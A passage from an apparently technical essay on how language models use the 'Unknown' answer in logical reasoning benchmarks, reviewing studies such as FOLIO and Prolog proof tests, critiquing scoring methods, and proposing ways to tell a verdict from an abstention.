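The researchers attribute most of the effect to instruction tuning, the stage in which a base model learns from examples to follow requests. As well as testing Olmo, they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma at four sizes. Tuning increased false Unknowns in the two smallest sizes and made almost no difference in the two largest. It also increased accuracy. In the small models, each point of accuracy gained on FLD came with a rise of 0.8 to 1.5 points in false Unknowns.

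They suggest that training rewards Unknown too often, because people rating an answer can't tell whether the model could have solved the problem. None of the experiments varied the training data, so this is a conjecture. A tuned model may also just be better at using all the options it is offered.

Models answer Unknown more often on harder items. In FLD, the number of steps in the proof correlates with the answer Unknown at about 0.32 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Models also tend to repeat the answer on a given item. Asked three more times about items it had called Unknown, a model repeated the answer all three times on 66.1% of them. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, changed the rate by at most 7.4 points. In *WAKENLLM*, repeating the same prompt left more than 95% of the Unknowns unchanged. This consistency fits both a mistaken verdict and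 a lasting inability to solve the item.

The models in the 2026 study answered Unknown on 85.1% of unsettled items and 34.5% of settled ones. An Unknown is therefore evidence that the premises don't settle the question. In a test with equal numbers of each kind of item, about 71% of the Unknowns would be correct.

### Longer proofs

Difficulty has a larger effect in a study of much longer proofs. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) generated 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Each problem asks whether the program can prove a given statement. The proofs require chains of up to 22 rules, and at that length the median program has about 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Half of the statements are provable, and the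 researchers made the rest unprovable by altering one necessary fact.

The task has only two answers, so "unprovable" is not the same as Unknown. It covers everything the program fails to prove, as False does in a closed world. But it is a claim about the premises, and a model can wrongly answer "unprovable", just as it can wrongly answer Unknown, because it failed to find a proof that exists.

All eight models did well on short proofs. Beyond ten steps, most scored about 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 did best and still scored 67% at 20 steps. As proofs grew longer, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed, and by 16 to 18 steps they rarely answered anything else. GPT-5.5 also shifted toward "unprovable", but less strongly.

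Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are in effect giving up, but the models' reasoning often contains a definite false claim. On the longest problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labeled 97 of the 100 provable statements unsupported, wrongly claiming that conditions were missing. GPT-5.5 typically began the chain correctly, lost its place, and then claimed that some fact was absent. If the stated reasoning reflects what led to the answers, these errors are mistaken verdicts rather than abstentions.

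However, the explanations may be unreliable even when the answer is right. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times at the greatest depth, but it identified the altered fact in only 34 of them. It gave a vague proof in 15 and no reasoning in 14, and in 21 it cited a different fact as the reason, although the program could prove that fact. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 itself to classify the explanations, checking a tenth of them by hand.

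The Qwen3.5 models failed differently, often using up their allowance of about 82,000 output tokens before giving any answer, even on ten-step problems whose median length was only 2,500 tokens. In these cases the model neither made a claim about the program nor declined to make one. A three-way benchmark that recorded missing answers as Unknown would count them as correct on every unsettled item.

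Long proofs come with long programs, so the researchers also tested proofs of different lengths within the same program. Four open models averaged 85.5% accuracy on statements listed as facts and 68.3% on statements that took ten steps to prove. With a much shorter program, they looked up listed facts with 99% accuracy. Finding a fact in a long text and linking many facts are therefore separate sources of error, and either can make a provable statement look unsupported.

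### Unknown as a "compromise"

Some researchers treat a tendency towards Unknown as a virtue. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Flan-T5-small and Flan-T5-large, on FOLIO items written in English, in several formal notations, or in both. A mixture of English and CLIF, a notation that writes logical symbols as words such as "forall" and "implies", did best on unsettled items. The researchers call its effect "conservative" and suggest that predicting Unknown could be "the best compromise", since language models tend to invent answers when they do not know.

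That suggestion treats Unknown as an abstention, but the models had learned to reproduce FOLIO's labels, under which Unknown on a settled item is an error. The study did not measure whether the models were less confident when they predicted Unknown, so the compromise is a hypothesis about why they did so. It also fits the errors poorly. The large model labelled unsettled items False more often when it used CLIF, alone or with English, than when it used English only, and a model that defaults to Unknown when uncertain should make fewer such errors.

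### True or False on unsettled items

In several studies, models answer True or False on unsettled items more often than they answer Unknown on settled ones. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports that on FOLIO, GPT-4o answered True or False in 665 of 1,617 trials on unsettled items (41%) and Uncertain in 278 of 3,381 trials on settled ones (8%). In tests on FLD and FOLIO in *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o recognised just 27% of unsettled items when the prompt defined all three labels.

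Newer results vary with the model. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested four small open models on 204 FOLIO items. On items whose correct answer was Unknown, TinyLlama-1.1B gave True or False 82.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B only 3.2% of the time. Across all items, TinyLlama gave True or False 79.4% of the time and Qwen 7.4%. Each model therefore treated these items and the rest almost alike, so neither result reflects much skill at logic.

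In that study, Mohammad and Hasan assigned the Uncertain verdict themselves, based on each model's probability of answering "yes" to two questions. They asked first whether the premises entail the conclusion, and then whether the premises entail its negation. They recorded True if the probability of "yes" to the first question was at least 60% and at least 10 points higher than for the second, False if the reverse held, and Uncertain otherwise. TinyLlama's two probabilities added up to more than 100% on every item, which is incoherent if the premises are consistent.

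Qwen may have been giving a verdict of Unknown nearly every time, correctly on unsettled items and wrongly on the rest, though the researchers describe its behaviour as systematic abstention. A confident "no" to both questions is an Unknown verdict, but their rule gives it the same label as wavering between yes and no.

Models miss Unknowns for at least two reasons. One is closed-world reasoning, in which a model answers False because the premises do not prove the conclusion. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) lists confusion between False and Uncertain among the typical errors of GPT-4.1-mini on FOLIO. The model also makes the reverse error, answering Uncertain when the conclusion directly contradicts a premise.

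Outside knowledge is the other source of these errors. *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated logic problems, describes models using what they know about the world when they can't reach a conclusion from the premises. FOLIO's plausible stories make this easy, as in the item about moth antennae. On the *QMFOL* items whose correct answer is Unknown, the models' errors divide about evenly between True and False.

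In that benchmark, models wrongly answer Unknown more often on False items than on True ones. Most of the models score above 98% on True items, but even GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting calls 5.7% of False items Unknown. The paper attributes part of the difference to the models' tendency to reason forwards from the premises, which can miss a refutation, as with "Erin is blue" in ProofWriter.

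### How prompts shift the balance

*Instruction Boundary* shows how far a prompt alone can move a model between giving Unknown too often and giving it too rarely. Half of its logic items are settled and half are unsettled. One prompt explained each label, saying, for example, that Unknown means the conclusion "cannot be determined". A second listed the labels without explanation, and a third added worked examples. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on settled items, then on unsettled ones.

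| Model | Labels explained | Labels only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.5 / 76.0 | 23.2 / 50.4 | 99.4 / 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.5 / 27.3 | 12.3 / 69.8 | 80.7 / 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 / 85.8 | 0.3 / 58.1 | 77.4 / 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.1 / 52.3 | 45.3 / 57.1 | 54.1 / 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0 / 66.6 | 19.5 / 62.0 | 88.2 / 18.3 |

GPT-4o missed most Unknowns when the labels were explained. Without explanations, it did well on unsettled items but failed on nearly all settled ones. Its overall accuracy changed little, from 45% to 41%. The explanations hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Worked examples raised accuracy on settled items in all five models, but accuracy on unsettled items fell sharply in three of them. The researchers attribute this to the labels on the examples and describe much of the apparent gain as a shift in bias.

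A hint in the prompt can determine a model's answer. When the prompt suggested a label, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% on settled items and 100% on unsettled ones, so they must have answered Unknown every time. Both models are now old, and the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Even a prompt that defines the labels properly can contain a misleading rule of thumb. The FOLIO prompt of Nguyen and colleagues includes the tip that the outcome is "often uncertain" when rules mention vague entities such as "some objects". But if some nurse on a ward speaks French and every nurse there is trained in CPR, then someone who speaks French is trained in CPR. A model that relied on the tip would answer Uncertain here, although the correct label is True.

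Models may also ignore the prompt's rule for handling missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models treat missing information as unknown or as false, as the prompt directs. Accuracy across models ranged from 71.2% to 99.9% overall, and from 18.2% to 99.3% on items whose correct answer changes with the rule. Some models answered "unknown" even though the prompt told them to count missing information as false. Such an answer may be the verdict that would be correct in an open world, where missing information counts as unknown.

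How much a model can reason before answering also affects how often it answers Unknown. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered Unknown on 75.5% of their FOLIO items when the prompt forbade written reasoning. Only about a third of FOLIO's conclusions are unsettled, so more than half of those answers must have been false Unknowns. In *QMFOL*, GPT-5.4 leans strongly towards Unknown with reasoning switched off and much less with reasoning set to high. Written reasoning does not remove the problem, since the three models that Ling's group tested in 2026 all reasoned before answering and still gave a false Unknown on about a third of settled items.

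## Tests that tell a verdict from an abstention

A three-way item contains two questions. The *entailment question* asks whether S entails H, and the *refutation question* asks whether S entails not-H. A tester can put each question to a model separately and allow "yes", "no" or "undecided" as an answer. The two answers show whether the model left either question undecided, which a single "Unknown" does not show.

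### The two-question grid

| | Refutation question: yes | Refutation question: no | Refutation question: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment question: yes | Contradiction | True | True |
| Entailment question: no | False | Unknown verdict | Partial abstention: False or Unknown |
| Entailment question: undecided | False | Partial abstention: True or Unknown | Full abstention |

If the premises are consistent, "yes" to whether they entail H implies "no" to whether they entail not-H, and vice versa. A model that has proved H therefore doesn't need to look for a refutation, and the verdict is True even if the model answers "undecided" to the second question. An Unknown verdict requires "no" to both questions.

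Partial abstentions have no name in a three-way benchmark, but they are easy to find. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning about Jack and the iPhone amounts to "no" and "undecided", which leaves both False and Unknown possible, but it answered Uncertain.

The answer "no" is the grid's weak point, because two failed searches for a proof can produce the same pair of answers as an Unknown verdict. The problem gets worse if the tester does not allow "undecided", because a model that cannot decide must then answer "yes" or "no", and "no" is the natural choice without a proof. Most of the published tests below have this weakness.

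### The negation method

Huang and colleagues designed a procedure called CGD-PD (Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation) to reduce false Unknowns. It relies on the fact that negating a statement H swaps True and False but leaves Unknown unchanged. If "Maria is trained in CPR" is True, then "Maria is not trained in CPR" must be False. If "Tom is a nurse on the ward" is Unknown, then "Tom is not a nurse on the ward" must be Unknown too.

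The procedure works as follows:

1. The model labels H and, in a separate call, not-H. If one label is True and the other False, the procedure returns the label for H.
2. If either label is Unknown, the model gets that question again, along with its earlier answer. To keep Unknown, it must name the missing premise and, where possible, quote the part of the text that shows the gap.
3. If one label is now True or False and the other is still Unknown, the procedure works out the answer from the decided one. Unknown for H and True for not-H, for example, gives False.
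4. If both labels are still Unknown, the model answers the entailment and refutation questions with "yes" or "no". "Yes" and "no" gives True, "no" and "yes" gives False, and any other pair gives Unknown.
5. If both labels are True, or both are False, the model sees the conflict and chooses between the two consistent readings.

Each item takes two to six calls. Huang and colleagues tried the procedure on 204 FOLIO items and compared it with a single call. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

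| | GPT-5.2, single call | GPT-5.2, CGD-PD | Claude Sonnet 4.5, single call | Claude Sonnet 4.5, CGD-PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| False Unknowns (135 settled items) | 56 | 49 | 98 | 72 |
| True and False confused (135 settled items) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Missed Unknowns (69 unsettled items) | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Average calls per item | 1 | 4.36 | 1 | 4.91 |

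The procedure changed 34 of Claude's answers, and the number of Unknowns fell by 34, so every change replaced an Unknown with True or False. Of these changes, 26 were on settled items, and 22 of those were correct, whereas guessing would have got about 13 right. Claude could therefore find the right answer to some items it had called Unknown, although 72 false Unknowns remained after all the extra questions. The other eight changes were on unsettled items, where the procedure replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

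These recoveries do not show that the original Unknowns were abstentions, because asking again can help both a model that was undecided and one that had wrongly concluded that a premise was missing.

GPT-5.2 gained nine correct answers, and chance may account for some of that gain. In one of the paper's worked cases, the premises leave open whether "The Picuris Mountains are in Texas" is true. The single-call baseline answered False, and CGD-PD returned Unknown. But under the rules above, an item that starts with True or False for H cannot end as Unknown. The paper's record shows that the procedure's first call had already answered Unknown, although it put the same question to the same model at temperature zero. The model's answer had therefore changed before the negation played any part. The first call also differs from the baseline in the other worked case. Huang and colleagues give a 95%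 confidence interval of 1.5 to 7.4 points for the accuracy gain, but they calculated it by resampling items, so it doesn't cover variation between runs.

They also did not test a majority vote over four or five answers to the original question, which would have used the same number of calls. An earlier three-call version without the yes/no questions had the same accuracy as a single call on 500 training items, 63.2%, and gave slightly more Unknowns. So extra calls alone do not guarantee improvement, though a majority vote might still have done better than this three-call version.

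The result is also limited to items in logical notation and to labels given without written reasoning. A program can negate a statement in logical notation by writing "NOT:" in front of it, but negating English is harder. The negation of "every nurse is trained" is "some nurse is not trained", and a careless rewrite could give "every nurse is untrained". Huang and colleagues say that Claude's low baseline reflects the strict label-only format and is not the best the model could do.

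The negation relation has a more basic limit as a test for abstention. Unknown for both H and not-H is consistent whatever the reason for the answers, so a model that always answers Unknown passes the check on every item. The procedure sends such pairs on to steps 2 and 4 instead of accepting them at once, but those steps don't separate the two meanings either. The yes/no prompt tells the model to answer "yes" only if the premises entail the statement and "no" otherwise. A model that cannot tell will probably answer "no" twice, just like a model that has checked both sides and found neither entailed. The procedure also records "yes" to both questions as Unknown, although that is a contradiction.

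To prevent abstention, the prompts include an instruction not to use Unknown "as a response to uncertainty about your own reasoning". This defines the label correctly but leaves an uncertain model with no permitted answer. CGD-PD reduces false Unknowns, but those that remain are still a mixture of verdicts and abstentions.

### The commitment score

Mohammad and Hasan start from the same loophole, that a model can look consistent by never affirming anything. Their *commitment score* adds up the two probabilities from which they also derive the labels, p(H) for "yes" to the entailment question and p(¬H) for "yes" to the refutation question:

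c = p(H) + p(¬H)

A score above 1 is incoherent, and they argue that a score far below 1 indicates abstention. They recommend reporting commitment and coverage next to any measure of consistency, so that a model cannot get a good result by avoiding every claim.

The loophole exists, but a low score is not a sign of abstention. The table lists four pairs of probabilities and the label each pair gets under Mohammad and Hasan's thresholds.

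| p(H), p(¬H) | What the model is saying | Commitment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03 | S entails H | 0.98 | True |
| 0.02, 0.03 | S entails neither | 0.05 | Uncertain |
| 0.50, 0.50 | Undecided on both questions | 1.00 | Uncertain |
| 0.90, 0.85 | S entails both | 1.75 | Uncertain |

In the models' instructions, "no" means that the premises do not entail the conclusion. A model with the probabilities 0.02 and 0.03 therefore assigns 98% probability to S not entailing H and 97% to S not entailing not-H. On an unsettled item, this is a confident and correct Unknown verdict, but under the score it counts as almost completely uncommitted. The model with 0.50 and 0.50 cannot answer either question, but its score is 1.00, which the paper derives as the ideal value. Both models get the label Uncertain, and so does the model that contradicts itself.

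The mistake comes from confusing the probability that the premises entail H with the probability that H is true. The questions are about entailment, and the premises may entail neither H nor ¬H, in which case p(H) and p(¬H) should both be close to zero. If p(H) were instead the probability that H is true, the two should always add up to 1, and 0.50 each would be a sensible response to premises that leave H open.

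Mohammad and Hasan switch between these readings. One of their worked examples asks whether Maria studies every night, given that she is a student and that some students study every night. They write that the ideal model gives moderate probability to both questions, but under their own instructions it should answer both with a firm "no". In a proof, they describe a model with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 as abstaining and call one with 0.90 and 0.05 strictly more useful. The correct verdict in the Maria example is Unknown, which the model with 0.90 and 0.05 would miss.

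A perfect reasoner would have a commitment of 1 on every settled item and 0 on every unsettled one, so the averages for each label are more informative than the overall average.

| | True items | False items | Unsettled items | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
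| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 79.4% | 34.3% |

None of the four models comes close. Qwen2.5-1.5B separates settled from unsettled items most clearly, but its gap is only about 0.15. Its overall average of 0.67 is close to the 0.70 a perfect reasoner would get on this set, yet it answers 60% of the items wrongly, so a good average doesn't show that a model answers correctly.

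The figures call for some caution because they conflict. The coverage figures for each label imply that Qwen2.5-3B answered True or False on 12 items, but the overall coverage figure implies 15. Mohammad and Hasan also count 62 unsettled items in the 204-item FOLIO validation set, but Huang and colleagues' results imply 69.

Qwen2.5-3B's firm "no" to nearly every question could be a blanket Unknown verdict or just a preference for the word "no", and the probabilities alone do not show which. The same doubt applies to Mohammad and Hasan's inference that the larger model learned "to hedge, not to reason". They base it on an 83% fall in commitment between the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, while accuracy barely changed. They may be right that the larger model did not learn to reason, but a model that moves from a weak "no" to a firm one is hedging less.

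A simple fix would be to measure how far each probability is from 0.5, for instance with |2p − 1|. The pair 0.02 and 0.03 then scores 0.96 and 0.94, while 0.50 and 0.50 both score zero, which separates a firm double "no" from indecision. This measure would not detect a model's general bias toward "no", so comparing settled and unsettled items would still be necessary.

### Bilateral evaluation

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of questions for factual claims. They ask the model in one prompt whether it can verify a claim, and in another whether it can refute it. They call this *bilateral evaluation*, after the view in philosophy of logic that denying a statement is a distinct act, not merely a failure to assert it.

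They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 claims from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. They counted a model as giving a definite judgement if it could either verify or refute a claim, and as abstaining if it could do both or neither. As a baseline, they asked the models just once whether each claim was true or false.

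The bilateral method scored higher than the baseline on the claims it judged. For the larger models on SimpleQA, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.736, compared with 0.657 for the baseline. But it judged only 58% of the SimpleQA claims, while the baseline judged them all. If the remaining 42% were harder, the baseline would also have scored higher without them. The result shows that a definite bilateral judgement is fairly good evidence that the method is right about the claim. It doesn't show that asking two questions works better than asking one and dropping the least confident answers.

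The method usefully divides the remaining claims into those the model marks as both verifiable and refutable and those it marks as neither. On SimpleQA with one of the prompts, the GPT models marked 59.0% of claims as both and about 0.1% as neither, while the Claude models marked 19.6% as both and 30.4% as neither. A coverage figure would count all of these as abstentions, although the GPT models were giving two answers that contradict each other.

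The meaning of "neither" depends on the task. Each claim in these two sets is either correct or incorrect, so a model that can neither verify nor refute one lacks knowledge, and Allen and colleagues reasonably interpret the two responses as ignorance. In a logic item, the premises are the only relevant information, and "neither" may be a complete and correct answer. The same two responses can therefore be an abstention in a factual test and an Unknown verdict in a logical one, so anyone who applies the method to FOLIO has to change the interpretation.

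Even for factual claims, ignorance is not always the best explanation for an "unknown" answer. One example in the paper is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model could not verify it because people had reached the continent earlier, and could not refute it because the date is right from a European perspective. The paper attributes this to gaps in the model's knowledge, but the model's explanation suggests that it knew the relevant history and objected to the wording of the claim.

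Their formal system includes a third value, "undefined", for each question, to cover a model that gives neither of the responses a prompt asks for. This value never occurred in the 14,400 evaluations. The prompts told the models to end with one of two fixed lines, such as "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and they did so every time. This result reveals little about whether the models were ever undecided, because the format gave them no line for saying so.

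### Offering "I cannot decide"

A direct way to separate the two meanings is to add a fourth answer, "I cannot decide", to True, False and Unknown. The prompt would define Unknown as the claim that the premises entail neither H nor its negation, and "I cannot decide" as the answer for a model that has not established any of the other three. None of the three-way experiments described so far offered both Unknown and an answer like this. Ling and colleagues offered "I don't know" only in place of Unknown.

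Suppose a model gives 30 false Unknowns on 100 settled items when it has three options. With the fourth option, 20 of them become "I cannot decide" and 10 remain Unknown. The natural interpretation is that 20 were abstentions and 10 were mistaken verdicts. The same comparison on unsettled items would let us estimate how many correct Unknowns were abstentions that happened to match the label, which no three-way score can show.

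This interpretation assumes that the model follows the definitions, but it may not. Ling and colleagues' models used "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" about equally often, so a model might treat the two options as synonyms and divide its answers between them. Adding an option can also produce answers the model would not otherwise have given, as adding Unknown did.

A tester can check for both problems by looking at which items get each answer. Unknown verdicts should be much more common on unsettled items than on settled ones. "I cannot decide" should become more common as proofs get longer and should almost disappear on one-step items. If both answers follow the same pattern, the model is not distinguishing between them. If "I cannot decide" turns up often on items like "Maria is trained in CPR", the model is choosing it just because it is offered.

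The format also loses detail, because "I cannot decide" covers three cells of the grid. A model that has ruled out True but has not decided on False gives the same answer as one that has decided on neither. Asking the entailment and refutation questions separately, with "undecided" allowed for each, distinguishes these cases but requires a second call.

### Separate fields for truth value and action

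People often need to know what a model will do when it answers Unknown. Belardinelli and colleagues include a test of this in ClosureBench, their benchmark on whether models follow a stated rule for missing information. In one scenario, a rule permits a software service to deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The service has passed its tests, but the record does not mention approval. The statement that the service may deploy is therefore unknown under an open-world rule and false under a closed-world rule, which treats the record as complete.

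An extension called Ask/Act also has the model choose an action. The model should approve if the statement is true, deny if it is false, and request information if it is unknown. When the stated rule made the statement false, four of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 39% of cases instead of denying the request. Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

These results show that a false Unknown has consequences, but the action field does not distinguish an abstention from a verdict. Each truth value has exactly one correct action, so the correct action adds no information to the correct truth value. The benchmark also offers no suitable action for a model that has the whole record but cannot work out what follows from it. Requesting a missing fact would be wrong, because no fact is missing. To detect abstention, the benchmark would need items whose answers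 are settled but hard to work out, and an additional action, such as passing the case to a colleague.

ClosureShift, an extension of ClosureBench, gives better clues about why a model answers "unknown". The facts and the statement stay the same over three turns while the list of complete categories changes. On the first turn, no category is complete, so the statement is unknown. On the second turn, all of them are, so it is false. On the third turn, the list is shorter, but in half of the 100 dialogues it still includes the category that matters, so the answer should remain false. The models handled the change from unknown to false almost perfectly. When the answer should have remained false on the third turn, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro went back to "unknown" in 4% of cases, Mistral Medium 3.5 in 33% and Llama 4 Scout in 97%.

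The models had just answered "false" from the same facts, so inability probably doesn't explain why they returned to "unknown". They more likely misjudged what the shorter list covered, which would make these answers mistaken verdicts. This argument depends on the items being very easy and would not apply to long proofs.

A third extension, SourceScope, divides the record between a source that is complete for certain categories and one that is not. The model has to state the truth value, the source it relied on, and whether it treated a missing fact as leaving the question open. Belardinelli and colleagues report that Mistral Medium 3.5 got the truth value right on 91.6% of items and all three fields right on 79.3%. On about 12% of items, the model gave the right truth value with incorrect grounds. A field for the grounds reveals more about the basis for an "unknown" than a field for the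 action, but neither lets the model answer "I could not tell".

### Asking for proof of the Unknown

All the tests so far depend on what a model reports about its own answer. A tester can instead ask the model to prove that the item is unsettled by describing two situations, one with H true and one with H false. A program can check both against the formulas. If both pass, the Unknown label is correct.

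Such a proof is also hard to produce by luck. In the ward example, with Maria and Tom as the only people and nursing and CPR training as the only properties, there are 16 possible situations. Only two fit the premises, one where Tom is a nurse and one where he isn't. A model that picked a situation at random for each half of the task would succeed once in 256 attempts on average, while guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time.

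*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, already includes half of this test. It asks models for a countermodel with exactly three objects to an invalid argument. A solver had certified that each argument was invalid, but that guarantees only a countermodel of some size, so a further check confirmed that each argument had one with three objects. Every argument in the task is invalid, so the task measures whether a model can build a countermodel but not whether it recognises when none exists. To test an Unknown label, it would have to include settled items and ask for the second situation too.

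Benchmark makers can apply the same standard to their own labels. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026), which tests models on the logic of necessity and possibility, provides a small countermodel for each invalid case in its core set, and a separate program has checked each one. It never labels an argument invalid just because a prover failed to prove it.

Asking for the missing fact, as CGD-PD does, is a weaker version of the test. A model that has not used the rule about nurses can easily produce a fact that seems to be missing for "Maria is trained in CPR", such as whether she took the course. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the premises their models produced were really missing. For a proper test, the model must produce two facts, one that would make H true and one that would make it false. A solver must then confirm that each fact is consistent with the premises and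 has the stated effect. "Maria never learned CPR" would fail because it contradicts the premises.

A model that passes has shown that it can justify an Unknown verdict, but it may have worked out the justification only when asked for it. A tester should therefore ask for the situations before the label. A model that fails on an unsettled item may still have reached a sound verdict and made a mistake writing out the details. For items in English, someone has to translate the situations or the premises before a program can compare them.

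On a settled item no correct pair exists, but the model's attempt can still help tell a verdict from an abstention. Suppose a model answers Unknown to "Maria is trained in CPR" and describes a ward on which Maria is a nurse and is not trained in CPR. The checker rejects this situation because it breaks the rule that every nurse on the ward is trained. The answer is then a mistaken verdict, since the model presented as possible a situation that the premises rule out, and the broken rule is the premise it failed to apply. If the model cannot describe any situation, an abstention is the more likely explanation.

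## Scoring and calibration when Unknown is one of the answers

A model's confidence in an Unknown verdict is the probability it assigns to that label. If it assigns 0.05 to True, 0.05 to False and 0.90 to Unknown, it is confident that the premises leave the conclusion open, and it should answer Unknown. If the probabilities are instead 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it rates the three labels about equally likely. Its best guess, True, would be wrong about two times in three, which is a good reason to abstain.

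### Confidence in the label and confidence in the conclusion

The table lists the probability that H is true separately from the probability that its label is Unknown. These are the probabilities a careful reader would assign after accepting the premises about the ward. The premises don't mention Tom's coin or Paris.

| Conclusion | Probability that it is true | Probability that its label is Unknown |
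|---|---|---|
| The coin Tom tossed this morning landed heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 |
| Maria is trained in CPR | 1 | 0 |

The reader can't tell how the coin landed but is certain of the label. If the premises are true, everything they entail is true and everything they refute is false, which gives

P(S ⊨ H) ≤ P(H is true) ≤ 1 − P(S ⊨ ¬H).

The width of the range is the probability that the label is Unknown. For the coin, the range runs from 0 to 1, so being certain that the label is Unknown puts no limit on the chance of heads.

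A tester who asks a model for its confidence therefore has to specify what the confidence is about. If a model answers Unknown on the coin item and adds "50%", that figure may refer to the chance of heads, which would be correct. If the tester records it as confidence in the label Unknown, the model looks badly underconfident on an easy item.

### The threshold for abstaining

Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and "I cannot decide" earns 0. Let p be the probability of the model's most likely label, whichever of the three it is. The expected score for giving that label is

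p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p > λ/(1 + λ). A model that wants the highest expected score should answer above this threshold and abstain below it.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Expected score at p = 0.90 | Expected score at p = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −1.64 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | −5.60 |

With three labels, the most likely one always has a probability of at least a third, so a penalty below half a point never makes abstaining worthwhile.

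Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The best policy is then to reject whenever the top probability is at most 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above. A classifier for K classes has K + 1 possible outputs, including rejection. On a three-way logic item, Unknown is one of the three classes, alongside True and False, and rejection is a fourth output.

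The rule is only as reliable as its probabilities, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out are hard to estimate with deep neural networks. They also observe that the rule does not always need exact values. At a rejection cost of 0.2, the decision is the same whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. Their method trains the classifier to judge only whether each class passes the threshold.

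### When Unknown doubles as a free abstention

A tester who wants to discourage guessing may penalise wrong answers but exempt Unknown because they see it as a modest answer. Unknown still earns 1 point on an unsettled item. Suppose λ = 1 and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to True, 0.10 to False and 0.30 to Unknown.

| Answer | Expected score if Unknown counts as a verdict | Expected score if Unknown is exempt from the penalty |
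|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Unknown | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 | 0.30 |
| "I cannot decide" | 0 | 0 |

Under the exemption, Unknown has a higher expected score than True, although the model gives True twice the probability. Of the Unknowns that a model answers with these probabilities, 70% will be wrong. If the model has ruled out False, True becomes the better choice only when its probability is above 2/3. For a penalty of λ, this threshold is (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), which is 2/3 when λ = 1 and 0.80 when λ = 3.

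The exemption also makes the fourth answer, "I cannot decide", useless. It always scores zero, whereas the expected score for Unknown is its probability of being correct, which is never below zero. Training on this score would therefore teach a model to write Unknown instead of abstaining openly.

Plain accuracy does not distort the choice of label in this way. With no penalty, the expected score is 0.60 for True and 0.30 for Unknown, so the more likely label scores higher. But plain accuracy gives a model no reason to abstain.

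### Two readings of the same 204 answers

Huang and colleagues' results with a single call per FOLIO item (135 settled, 69 unsettled) show how much depends on the reading of Unknown. The counts again follow from their percentages. The last two columns show hypothetical models, one that always answers Unknown and one that makes no mistakes.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Always Unknown | Flawless |
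|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers (correct) | 117 (61) | 154 (56) | 204 (69) | 69 (69) |
| True or False answers (correct) | 87 (69) | 50 (30) | 0 | 135 (135) |
| **Unknown as a verdict:** accuracy | 63.7% | 42.2% | 33.8% | 100% |
| **Unknown as an abstention:** coverage | 42.6% | 24.5% | 0% | 66.2% |
| **Unknown as an abstention:** answered accuracy | 79.3% | 60.0% | none | 100% |

If Unknown counts as a verdict, GPT-5.2 answered every item and got 63.7% right. If it counts as an abstention, GPT-5.2 answered fewer than half the items and got 79.3% of those right. The second score excludes its 61 correct Unknown verdicts. Under that reading, even a model that got every item right would appear to abstain on the third of the items whose correct answer is Unknown.

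The first reading is fairer here because the prompt defined Unknown as a verdict. Answered accuracy is still useful because it shows how far to trust the model when it answers True or False. A more neutral name, such as "precision of True and False", would avoid implying that Unknown answers were refusals.

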